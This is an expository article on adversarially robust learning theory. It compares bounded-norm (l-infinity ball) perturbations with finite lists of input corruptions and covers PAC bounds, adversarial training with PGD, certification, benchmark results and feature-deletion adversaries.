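# Bounded-norm perturbations and finite lists of corruptions: two models of adversarial learning and how their results transfer

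## Learning when test inputs can be altered

Adversarially robust learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies classifiers whose inputs an opponent may change before the classifier receives them. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an e-mail. Learning theory usually assumes that the inputs a classifier receives in use come from the same source as its training data, which lets researchers calculate quite exactly how much data a learner needs. An opponent who changes inputs breaks this assumption. Practical concern about such changes dates largely from 2013, when researchers found that they could fool image classifiers with noise too faint for a person to notice. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) also mentions small stickers on traffic signs that mislead self-driving cars.

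*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) begins with a naive spam filter that memorises every message its user has marked as spam. A better filter learns which words tend to occur in spam, but this gives the sender a reason to misspell those words or pad the advertisement with a paragraph of news. A human reader still recognises the advertisement, but the filter receives a different input. How well any filter can do against such a sender depends on what the sender can change, and there are two common ways to specify this.

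In the *ball model*, an input is a vector of p numbers, and the adversary may shift each of them by at most a small amount r. This model suits images, where the numbers are pixel values. In the *finite-corruption model*, every input has a list of at most k alternatives, and the adversary may substitute any item on the list, however little it resembles the original. This suits spam filtering when the spammer has a known stock of tricks. Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015) proposed the finite lists for learning in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*. They give the example of a manager who rounds an employee's reported hours up or down to influence a decision about a bonus.

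### Ordinary learning

Both models build on ordinary learning theory, in which an *example* is a pair (x, y) of an input x and its label y, here always 0 or 1. The learner receives a sample of n examples drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution D and outputs a classifier h. The *0–1 loss* of h on (x, y) is 1 if h(x) ≠ y and 0 otherwise. The *training error* of h is its average loss over the sample. Its *true error* is its expected loss over D, which is the probability that h misclassifies a fresh example from D. The goal is a small true error, but the learner can compute only the training error because D is unknown.

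A classifier with a small training error can still have a large true error. Suppose that half of all mail is spam and that no message ever recurs. A filter that memorises the spam in its sample and lets every other message through makes no mistakes on the sample, but it misses all new spam, so its true error is 1/2. The usual remedy is to fix a restricted set of classifiers in advance, called the *hypothesis class* H, and then choose the member of H that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. This rule is called *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM.

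Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning requires that, for any accuracy ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size n at which the learner, with probability at least 1 − δ, outputs a classifier with true error at most ε. The same n must work for every distribution D. This is the *realizable* version, which assumes that some member of H has zero true error. The *agnostic* version drops that assumption and requires a true error within ε of the best in H.

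For a finite class H in the realizable case, ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough for ERM to find a classifier with true error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Call a classifier bad if its true error exceeds ε. A given bad classifier makes no mistake on n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that any bad classifier in H makes no mistake on the sample is at most |H|e^(−εn), which is at most δ when n ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε. ERM always picks a classifier with no mistakes on the sample, so it picks a bad one with probability at most δ.

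The agnostic case needs a different argument, since even the best classifier in H may make errors. The argument uses *uniform convergence*, which means that with high probability, training error and true error are close for every member of H at once. Suppose they always differ by at most ε/2. Then the classifier ERM chooses has a true error at most ε/2 above its training error, its training error is no higher than the best classifier's, and the best classifier's training error is at most ε/2 above its true error. The chosen classifier's true error is therefore at most ε above the best classifier's. For a finite class, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples suffice.

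With a million classifiers, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the realizable formula, which scales as 1/ε, gives 369 examples, while the agnostic formula, which scales as 1/ε², gives 15,292. A single mistake on the sample rules out a classifier in the realizable case, but an agnostic learner has to distinguish an error rate of, say, 0.20 from one of 0.25, and the random fluctuation of an average shrinks only like 1/√n.

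### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Most interesting classes are infinite, so we count the different labelings a class can produce on a finite set of inputs rather than the classifiers in it. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it can produce every possible labeling of them. Its *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* d is the size of the largest set it shatters.

On the line, the classifier with threshold b labels x as 1 if x ≥ b and as 0 otherwise. A single point can receive either label. Two points cannot receive all four labelings, because no threshold labels the left one 1 and the right one 0. So d = 1, although there are infinitely many thresholds. Krishnamurthy (2017) points out in *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that d rises to 2 if reversed thresholds are also allowed. Intervals, which label the points inside them 1, also have dimension 2, because they cannot label the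 outer two of three points 1 and the middle one 0.

By *Sauer's lemma*, a class of VC dimension d produces at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) labelings on n points, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. For n > d + 1 the sum is at most (en/d)^d, which is polynomial in n, whereas the number of all labelings is 2^n. Thresholds and intervals attain the sum. On 20 points there are 1,048,576 labelings, of which thresholds produce 21 and intervals 211.

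The proof shows the slightly stronger result that, on any finite set C, the class produces at most as many labelings as there are subsets of C that it shatters, counting the empty set. It uses induction on the size of C. After we remove a point c, each labeling of the remaining points extends to c in one or two ways, so the number of labelings of C is the number of labelings of the remaining points plus the number of those that extend both ways. By induction, the first number is at most the number of shattered subsets that omit c. The second is at most the number of shattered subsets that contain c, because whenever the labelings that extend both ways shatter a subset, the class shatters that subset together with c.

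Krishnamurthy gets from this count to uniform convergence by imagining a second sample of size n and comparing the training errors on the two samples, rather than training error with true error. Swapping a pair of examples between the samples does not change their joint distribution, so each pair can be given a random sign. The class has at most as many distinct behaviours on the 2n points as the lemma permits. If that number is N, the expected largest gap between training and true error is at most √(2 ln(2N)/n), which is about 0.046 for thresholds and 10,000 examples.

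The random signs also lead to a second measure of richness. The *Rademacher complexity* of a class F of real-valued functions on points w₁, …, wₙ is

E_σ [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(wᵢ) ],

where the σᵢ are independent and equal +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* explains it as the average degree to which the class can correlate with random noise on the sample. A single fixed function scores 0. A class with values ±1 that shatters the whole sample can match any pattern of signs and scores 1. The measure needs no 0–1 labels, which is useful later because some robust learners have losses that lie between 0 and 1.

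The theory of ordinary binary classification is essentially complete. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, and the same condition determines whether uniform convergence holds and whether ERM succeeds. Agnostic learning takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, and no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In the realizable case, the order is (d + log(1/δ))/ε. The standard analysis of ERM has an extra factor of log(1/ε) on d, which Hanneke removed in 2016 with a different learner. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) lists several later ways to reach the same rate. Without the log(1/δ) terms, the agnostic and realizable rates are d/ε² and d/ε, and they are the benchmark for learning with an adversary.

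### The perturbation map and robust error

A *perturbation map* U assigns to each input x the set U(x) of inputs that the adversary may substitute for it. In the ball model,

U(x) = { z : |zⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ r for every coordinate j },

which is a ball in the l-infinity norm, the norm that measures a vector by its largest coordinate. In the finite-corruption model U(x) is any set of at most k elements. Papers on the second model usually write ρ(x) for U(x), and they let the alternatives come from a different space than the originals.

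The *robust error* of a classifier h is

R_U(h) = E over (x, y) from D of [ sup over z in U(x) of 1{h(z) ≠ y} ].

The supremum is 1 if h mislabels at least one member of U(x), and 0 otherwise. So the robust error is the probability that a fresh example has some permitted alteration that h mislabels. The supremum is inside the expectation because the adversary chooses z after seeing x. The correct label for z is still y, just as a spam message is still spam after the sender rewrites it.

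For example, let H be the class of thresholds on [0, 1], with inputs uniform on that interval, true label 1 exactly when x ≥ 0.5, and r = 0.05. The threshold at 0.5 has zero true error, so the problem is realizable in the ordinary sense. But the adversary can push any input between 0.45 and 0.55 across the threshold, so its robust error is 0.1, and no other threshold does better. The problem is therefore not robustly realizable, which would require a member of H with zero *robust* error. Robust realizability is a much stronger assumption because it requires a gap around the decision boundary that contains no data.

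Even a short list of corruptions can cause a large robust error. If we replace the ball with the two-item list U(x) = {x, 1 − x}, the threshold at 0.5 gives the two items opposite labels for every x except 0.5, so its robust error is 1. The lowest robust error any threshold can achieve is 1/2, which a constant answer also achieves.

### Who acts, and when

Both models make three further assumptions. First, the training sample consists of correctly recorded, unaltered draws from D. Second, the learner knows U. Third, the adversary acts only at test time, after the learner has chosen a classifier, but may then alter every input. The first two assumptions let the learner generate the adversary's options by taking a training example (x, y) and labelling any z in U(x) with y. The second assumption is hard to meet in practice because spammers, for example, do not reveal their methods in advance.

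Poisoning, the corruption of training data, is a different problem, and Montasser explicitly separates the two. In the malicious-noise model, which Valiant introduced in 1985, the adversary may replace a small fraction of the examples arbitrarily. *Learning from Untrusted Data* allows a significant fraction of the data to be bad. In *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) study a learner whose sample comes from a corrupted distribution but which must predict the clean pattern, nearly the reverse of the situation here. Feige and colleagues point out that a malicious-noise adversary may change only a few examples but in any way, while theirs may change every example but only to corruptions on the list. A learner with poisoned data does not know which examples to trust, whereas one facing test-time attacks can trust its whole sample but sees only x in training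 and may be tested on any z in U(x).

### Robust learners

The definitions of PAC learning carry over with robust error in place of true error. In the realizable case the learner must reach robust error at most ε, and in the agnostic case it must come within ε of the lowest robust error in H. Setting U(x) = {x} recovers ordinary learning, so, as Hanneke and Shaeiri note, any sample size that suffices for every perturbation map must also satisfy the ordinary lower bounds. Up to constant factors, these are d/ε in the realizable case and d/ε² in the agnostic case.

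The robust counterpart of ERM is *robust empirical risk minimisation* (RERM), which chooses from H the classifier with the lowest robust error on the sample. Adversarial training, the standard defence for neural networks, approximates RERM by using gradient steps to search for damaging alterations and training on those it finds. Computing one classifier's robust training error takes at most nk evaluations with lists, but even this may be hard with balls, because each example then involves infinitely many points.

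RERM may fail even when ERM works. The uniform convergence argument still applies, but it now requires robust training error to be close to robust true error. This depends on the VC dimension of the class of robust losses, which can exceed d. The kind of classifier the learner may output therefore matters. A *proper* learner must output a member of H, while an *improper* one may output something else, such as a majority vote over several members. In ordinary learning this distinction makes little difference, since ERM is proper and nearly optimal. In robust learning, however, Montasser shows that an improper learner can learn some classes with d = 1 that no proper learner can.

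Work on finite lists mostly uses a *mixture*, which picks a member of H at random according to fixed weights each time it classifies. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2021) defines the loss of a mixture at z as the weighted average of its members' losses there, and the adversary picks the z in U(x) that makes this average largest. A mixture differs from a majority vote. If only one of three equally weighted classifiers is wrong at z, the mixture has loss 1/3 there and the vote has loss 0.

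The analysis of votes and mixtures also uses the *dual VC dimension* d*, which is the VC dimension after inputs and classifiers swap roles. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every pattern of answers occurs at some input. For thresholds, d* = 1, because an input that passes the higher of two thresholds also passes the lower. In general, d* is at most 2^(d+1) − 1. Some classes come close to this exponential bound, but for linear classifiers and many other natural classes, d* is equal to d or polynomial in it. When a learner samples classifiers to approximate a vote at every input at once, the number it needs depends on d*.

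## Perturbations inside an l-infinity ball

The ball model comes from *robust optimisation*, a field of applied mathematics concerned with decisions based on inaccurate data. The 2009 textbook *Robust Optimization*, by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, begins with a standard test problem in 1,000 variables. One of its constraints requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.4. If the weights are wrong by only 0.1%, the supposedly optimal solution may fall short by 104.9.

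Their remedy is to specify an *uncertainty set*, which contains every version of the data that the decision maker wants to guard against, and to choose the decision whose worst outcome over that set is best. If f(v, u) is the cost of decision v under data u, the *robust counterpart* of minimising f is

min over v of [ sup over u in the uncertainty set of f(v, u) ].

Ben-Tal and colleagues trace robust optimisation to work by A. L. Soyster in 1973 and date its revival to about 1997. In its basic form, the decision maker must commit before learning the true data and is responsible for the outcome only if the data lie inside the uncertainty set. Both conditions also apply to the ball model, where the learner has no guarantee against changes larger than r. However, robust optimisation does not allow constraints to be violated, while a learner usually accepts that its classifier will fail on some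 examples.

One chapter of the textbook applies the method to classification. It assumes that every coordinate of every training point may contain a measurement error of up to r, and minimises the total loss under the worst possible errors. These errors are in the training data, whereas the adversary in the ball model alters test inputs, but the computation is the same because both methods replace each training point with the worst point in the ball around it. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proves that an older method, the regularised support vector machine, which penalises large weights during training, is equivalent to a similar robust optimisation problem.

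Research on neural networks adopted the l-infinity ball for a different reason. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from the limited precision of sensors. A digital image with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to a change whose l-infinity norm is smaller than this. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) then joined the two lines of work by formulating the training of robust networks as a robust optimisation problem.

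### An exact answer for linear classifiers

For linear classifiers we can calculate the worst perturbation by hand. It is convenient here to write the labels as −1 and +1. A linear classifier with weights w answers with the sign of w·x, and its *margin* on an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the answer is correct. If the adversary adds δ to x, the margin becomes

y(w·x) + y(w₁δ₁ + … + w_pδ_p), with |δⱼ| ≤ r for every j.

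Each term of the second sum involves a different coordinate, so the adversary can minimise the terms separately. The smallest possible value of ywⱼδⱼ is −r|wⱼ|, which the adversary reaches by shifting coordinate j the full distance r in the direction that hurts. The worst-case margin is therefore

y(w·x) − r‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A constant offset in the classifier makes no difference to this calculation, since the adversary cannot change it.

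With w = (2, −1), x = (0.6, 0.3) and y = +1, the margin is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 and ‖w‖₁ = 3. If r = 0.25, the adversary moves the input to (0.35, 0.55) and the margin falls to 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15, so the answer is still correct. If r = 0.35, the worst input is (0.25, 0.65) and the margin is −0.15, so the classifier gets it wrong. The answer flips at r = 0.9/3 = 0.3, where the margin reaches zero.

The formula also explains why changes too faint to see can cause so many errors. The l-infinity norm of a perturbation does not grow with the number of coordinates, but the perturbation's effect on the margin can. If an image consists of 3,072 numbers, every weight has size 0.01, and r = 8/255, the adversary can lower the margin by 0.96. Randomly shifting each number up or down by r typically changes the margin by only about 0.02, because most of the shifts cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear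 classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. At r = 0.25, the worst perturbation raised the error rate to 99%.

Most training methods use a loss that decreases as the margin grows. As Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, write it, the worst-case loss is then simply the ordinary loss at the worst-case margin. One such loss is the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − margin), for which Ben-Tal and colleagues had already derived the worst case:

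max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + r‖w‖₁).

Minimising its sum over the sample is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. In the example above, the hinge loss is 0.1 without an adversary and 0.85 at r = 0.25.

This resembles *L1 regularisation*, but L1 regularisation adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss, whereas here r‖w‖₁ is subtracted from the margin inside the loss. If ‖w‖₁ = 3 and r = 0.25, an example with a margin of 5 has a worst-case margin of 4.25 and so no hinge loss, but a penalty of r‖w‖₁ outside the loss would still add 0.75 to the training loss. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the difference was large in practice. Adversarial training of a neural network worked well at r = 0.25, but an L1 penalty on its first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025. The term r‖w‖₁ is also why linear classifiers may need more data in the ball model.

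### The min-max objective

For a neural network with parameters θ, the training problem of Mądry and colleagues is, on a sample of n examples,

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over z in U(xᵢ) of L(θ, z, yᵢ) ].

If L were the 0–1 loss, this would be RERM. But the gradient of the 0–1 loss is zero almost everywhere, so it cannot be used to improve the attack or the network. L is therefore usually the *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. With two labels, a network that misclassifies an example gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so its cross-entropy on that example is at least ln 2. Dividing the objective by ln 2 gives an upper bound on the robust training error if the inner maxima are computed exactly.

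*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) is the usual method for the inner maximum, although here its steps increase the loss. For a training example (x, y), it works as follows.

1. Choose a random starting point z in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z, holding the network fixed.
3. Increase each coordinate of z by a step size α if its partial derivative is positive, and decrease it by α if the derivative is negative.
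4. Project z back into the ball by cutting off any coordinate that has left the interval from xⱼ − r to xⱼ + r. For images, also cut off values outside the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are z ← Π(z + α sign(∇L)), where Π is the projection. The linear case motivates using only the sign of the gradient, since the worst point there is always a corner of the ball, determined by the signs of the weights. The *fast gradient sign method* of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size r from x. It finds the worst point exactly for linear classifiers and approximately for networks.

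Training then alternates between the two problems. PGD finds a damaging z for each example in a small batch, and the learner takes an ordinary gradient step on θ as if those points were the data. A theorem by Danskin justifies this for smooth losses. The gradient of a maximum is the gradient at the point that attains it, so the learner can ignore how the worst point moves when θ changes. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, since the loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

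The result of adversarial training depends heavily on the strength of the attack used. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on single-step attacks at large radii, the networks learned to handle the points those attacks produced but had no resistance to PGD. The result also depends on the size of the network. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task sometimes gave every input the same label when trained against PGD.

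### Attacks and certificates

The loss of a deep network has many local maxima within a ball, so gradient steps may stop at one that is not the highest. Yin and colleagues point out that this can happen with just one hidden layer. Most networks contain units, called ReLUs, that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network is linear within each of many regions of the input space, with a different slope in each, and a gradient describes only the region around the current point. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Katz and colleagues that deciding exactly whether a ReLU network is robust at a given input is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

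Any point that an attack finds is a member of the ball, so the loss there cannot exceed the worst loss. An attack therefore gives a lower bound. A *certificate* gives an upper bound, by proving that no point in the ball has a higher loss than some stated value:

loss at the attack's point ≤ worst loss in the ball ≤ certified bound.

*Robust accuracy* is 1 minus the robust error. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on it, and the share of examples certified as correct is a lower bound.

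It can be hard to judge how close an attack comes to finding the worst perturbation in the ball. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, though they allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist. But in their own results, a longer search lowered the accuracy of their network for handwritten digits from 93.2%, against 40 steps of PGD from one start, to 89.3%, against 100 steps from each of 20 starts.

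One way to obtain a certificate is to bound how fast the network's output can change. A function is *L-Lipschitz* if its values at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. The score w·x of a linear classifier is Lipschitz with L = ‖w‖₁ in the l-infinity norm, so a margin of 0.9 with ‖w‖₁ = 3 certifies a radius of 0.9/3 = 0.3, the radius at which the answer flipped above. For a deep network, multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid L, but usually one so large that the certified radius is tiny. Brau and colleagues describe networks built from layers whose constant is at most 1, which yield a certificate from a single evaluation. Another method, *randomised smoothing*, classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label. It works with any base classifier, but it takes a lot of computation and its guarantees hold only with high probability.

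Adversarial training with PGD minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because PGD only approximates the inner maximum. A low value of this bound therefore does not establish that the network is safe. Training on a certified upper bound avoids this problem, but the learner may then lose accuracy by guarding against perturbations that do not exist.

### What the ball assumes

The definition of the ball combines several assumptions, which serve different purposes and can fail independently.

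The inputs must be vectors of numbers so that the adversary's change has a size and the loss has a gradient with respect to the input. An e-mail is a sequence of words, and there is no word 3% of the way from "prize" to "meeting". Words can be encoded as vectors, but most points in a ball around an encoded message do not correspond to any message.

The same norm and radius apply to every input, which lets researchers compare defences by a single number and simplifies the mathematics. For data that a linear classifier can separate, finding the classifier that tolerates the largest r is a linear program. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that the problem generally becomes non-convex when the relative sizes of the permitted errors differ between training points, although solving a series of convex problems still gives the answer. Real attacks need not be small in the chosen norm. A sticker on a traffic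 sign changes a few pixels by a lot, which puts the altered photograph outside any small l-infinity ball. The choice of radius is also somewhat arbitrary. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026, *Adversarial Frontiers*) varied it for ten defended image classifiers, and all ten moved by at least two places in the ranking.

Perturbation within an l-infinity ball is symmetric, meaning that if z is in the ball around x, then x is in the ball of the same radius around z. This is useful because a deployed classifier receives only the perturbed input z. If it assigns the same label to every point in the ball around z, it would have assigned that label to the original x too. Rounding is not symmetric, since a manager who rounds hours can turn 7.6 into 8 but not 8 into 7.6.

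An l-infinity ball contains infinitely many perturbations, including ones nobody has thought of. No algorithm can try them all, although a finite list can sometimes replace the ball. The limited precision of digital images makes the set finite, but it is still too large to search. At r = 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image can take up to 17 values, which allows up to about 10^3780 images. If the adversary has only a few known corruptions to choose from, there is no need to assume that it can use any perturbation in the ball.

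The l-infinity ball is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Every point outside a closed convex set has a unique nearest point inside it, so the projection in PGD is well defined. Efficient methods for robust linear programs also rely on convexity. The rotations of a photograph by up to ten degrees do not form a convex set, because averaging two rotated copies produces a double exposure rather than another rotated copy.

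The ball is also connected, so a path within it joins x to any alternative. If the classifier's score is continuous, the adversary can succeed only when the decision boundary passes through the ball, so robustness depends on the distance from x to the boundary. Distance does not determine robustness in this way for the list {x, 1 − x}, because the adversary can replace an input of 0.1 with 0.9, which is on the other side of the threshold at 0.5.

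Finally, nearby inputs must have the same label. Adversarial training depends on this whenever it gives a perturbed image the original's label. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and r is at least 0.5, the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues point out, and no classifier can recover the labels.

Labels can change at much smaller radii too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined attacks at the standard radius on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The best network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images. After a study with human participants and GPT-4, the researchers judged 727 of these invalid because the attack had spoiled the image itself. Even if people had correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy would have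 been only 90.46%. So part of the robust error measured at this radius comes from the assumption that attacks preserve labels, not from a weakness of the classifier.

### Current practice

Adversarial training with PGD is still the basis of the strongest defences on standard benchmarks, but its scale has grown. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, follow the leading recipe. On CIFAR-10, it uses r = 8/255 and ten PGD steps of 2/255, enough to cross the whole ball, and adds up to 50 million generated images to the real photographs. The training loss, TRADES, balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, they use r = 4/255 and start from networks that others had already trained on a broad range of images. Their own addition is to align the classifier's internal features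 with those of the image generator, which improved both clean and robust accuracy.

Researchers usually report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, and compare models on a public leaderboard called RobustBench. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 of its models, published between 2018 and 2024. The table shows averages for those that defend against l-infinity perturbations. The last column compares each model's accuracy on clean images with that of an undefended network of the same or a similar design.

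| Data set | r | Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the analysis is 75.28% accurate under attack and 93.6% accurate on clean images, compared with 99.5% on clean images for the best undefended model. In 2017 the network of Mądry and colleagues was 45.8% accurate under a weaker attack. Robustness has improved substantially since then, but the best defence still fails on about a quarter of the images at a radius where people would fail on about a tenth, according to the estimate above. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) calls robustness to norm-bounded perturbations a "toy" problem that remains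 largely unsolved.

The accuracies measured under attack are also only upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, and AutoAttack doesn't measure how loose they are. A high score may mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak. Scionis and colleagues tested alternative combinations of attacks on 13 defences, and in the l-infinity norm these combinations matched or exceeded AutoAttack on as many as ten. Certified accuracy would provide a lower bound, but Huang and colleagues note that certified defences often need more computation or do worse under attack than adversarially trained models.

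## Finite lists of corruptions without a distance

Feige and colleagues describe the adversary by listing its options instead of limiting how far it can move the input. Their model has a finite set X of clean inputs and a finite set Z of corrupted inputs, which may equal X. A known map ρ assigns each clean input x a set ρ(x) of at most k corrupted inputs from Z. An unknown function f gives each clean input its correct label.

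They treat classification as a *zero-sum game* in which the learner tries to minimise a loss and the adversary tries to maximise it. After the learner has chosen h, each round goes as follows.

1. Chance draws a clean input x from D.
2. The adversary sees x and picks some z in ρ(x).
3. The learner sees only z and outputs a number h(z) between 0 and 1.
4. The learner loses |h(z) − f(x)|.

If the correct label is 1, an output of 0.7 has a loss of 0.3, which is also the probability that a learner who answers 1 with probability 0.7 is wrong. If h always outputs 0 or 1, its expected loss against the best adversary is the robust error with U(x) = ρ(x). If h is a mixture, the adversary knows the weights but not which classifier the learner will draw. Suppose the mixture has two equally weighted classifiers, and each is wrong on a different item of the list. The adversary can then cause a loss of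 only 1/2, whereas an adversary who saw the draw first could always cause a loss of 1.

Feige and colleagues assume the worst case because some corruption is malicious, and because a guarantee against the worst choice from the list also holds against every other way of choosing from it, including random choice.

The list ρ(x) need not include x itself, so the robust error can be lower than the true error. This cannot happen in the ball model, where the adversary can always leave the input unchanged. For example, suppose the correct label is 1 exactly when x ≥ 0.5, and ρ(x) contains only 1 − x. A reversed threshold, which answers 1 when z ≤ 0.5, has zero robust error but misclassifies almost every clean input.

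Feige and colleagues also assume that each corrupted input z has at most k possible *origins*, meaning clean inputs x with z in ρ(x). This can be much more restrictive than the limit on alternatives. For example, if images have 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels and the adversary can set at most one pixel to 0, each image has at most 785 alternatives, counting itself. But the all-zero image can come from any of the 199,921 images with at most one non-zero pixel, so k would have to be at least that large.

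The limit on origins matters for a separate problem, *robust inference*, in which the learner knows D, can look up the correct label of any clean input, and must work back from z to its possible origins. Feige and colleagues solve this problem by finding a minimum vertex cover in a graph. A learner who works from a sample only needs to list the alternatives of its training inputs, and Attias and colleagues drop the limit. They have to, because they allow X to be infinite while Z stays finite, so at least one corrupted input has infinitely many origins.

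### Feature deletion

Finite sets of corruptions appeared in machine learning well before this general definition. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) studies an adversary who may set up to K of the p features of each input to zero. Its examples include spam whose telltale words disappear and cameras whose pixels fail. The limit K is necessary because an adversary who could zero every feature would leave no information about the input.

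The classifier is linear, with labels −1 and +1. Feature j contributes ywⱼxⱼ to the margin, so the worst deletion removes the K largest contributions, or only the positive ones if there are fewer than K. Suppose four features contribute 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3, for a margin of 1.3. Deleting one feature lowers the margin to 0.4, and deleting two lowers it to −0.1, so the classifier makes a mistake. The hinge loss rises from 0 to 0.6 and then to 1.1.

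In the ball model, the adversary subtracts the same amount, r‖w‖₁, from the margin of every example, whereas the damage from deletion depends on the example, and deleting a feature that is already zero has no effect. Different classifiers also do well against the two adversaries. Penalising ‖w‖₁ tends to concentrate the weight on a few features, which makes the classifier vulnerable to deletion. Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, therefore limit the largest weight, which encourages solutions that spread the weight over many features.

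Globerson and Roweis tested their method on artificial data with 20 features, one of them much more informative than the rest. As they deleted that feature from more of the test inputs, the error of an ordinary support vector machine rose, while the error of the classifier trained for deletion stayed roughly constant. They also trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. With K = 50 of the 784 pixels deleted, the worst deletions made a 5 look like a 3 and an 8 look very much like a 5. So a finite list does not guarantee that the original label still fits the altered input. Whoever writes the list has to check this, as does anyone choosing r for the ball.

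Dekel and Shamir replace the limit K with a limit on the total value of the deleted features. Each feature j has a value vⱼ, such as the price of a medical test, and the adversary can delete any set of features whose values sum to at most N. If every value is 1, the adversary can delete up to N features. The adversary chooses the set separately for each input and knows exactly how the classifier works.

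They also consider an adversary who chooses which features to corrupt but not their new values, which are random. This adversary does not fit the finite-corruption model because it cannot pick the resulting input from a list. They handle it by training against deletion with a larger safety margin. When every feature has value 1, the extra margin only needs to grow like √N because random errors partly cancel.

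Globerson and Roweis also assume that the adversary knows the classifier, which may be too pessimistic. In a later chapter in *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008), they and two co-authors concede that real spammers may not know the details of the filter. In practice they tune K on held-out data rather than treating it as a known fact about the adversary.

Both kinds of deletion are special cases of ρ, except for the version with random values. Feige and colleagues also allow corruptions other than deletion, and their learner can use any hypothesis class, not only linear classifiers.

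### Choosing a corruption before or after seeing the input

The closest predecessor of the finite-corruption model differs from it in the order of moves. Mansour's *Robust Probabilistic Inference* describes joint work with Aviad Rubinstein and Moshe Tennenholtz on a game between a predictor and an adversary who has a finite set of *modification rules*, each specifying how to alter every possible input. In their 2015 version, the adversary must commit to one rule before the input is drawn at random. Mansour's *Robust inference and local algorithms* compares this with the version of Feige and colleagues, where the adversary sees the input first.

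For a fixed classifier h and a set G of k rules g, the two adversaries can achieve

max over g in G of E[ 1{h(g(x)) ≠ y} ] ≤ E[ max over g in G of 1{h(g(x)) ≠ y} ].

The adversary must use one rule for all inputs on the left, but on the right it can choose a rule for each input, including the same rule every time. The right side is at most k times the left, since the maximum of k non-negative numbers is at most their sum.

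The gap can be as large as this bound allows. Suppose a filter looks for ten keywords, and every spam message contains exactly one of them, each equally often. The adversary has ten rules, each of which deletes every occurrence of one keyword. An adversary who must choose a rule before seeing the message gets 10% of the spam through, and choosing at random does not improve on this, while one who reads each message first can pick the matching rule and get all of it through.

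The threshold at 0.5 gives a smaller gap. Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the two rules are "add 0.05" and "subtract 0.05". An adversary that commits to one rule causes errors on only one side of the threshold, so the error is 0.05. If the adversary can choose a rule for each input, errors occur on both sides and the robust error is 0.1, the same as for the whole ball of radius 0.05.

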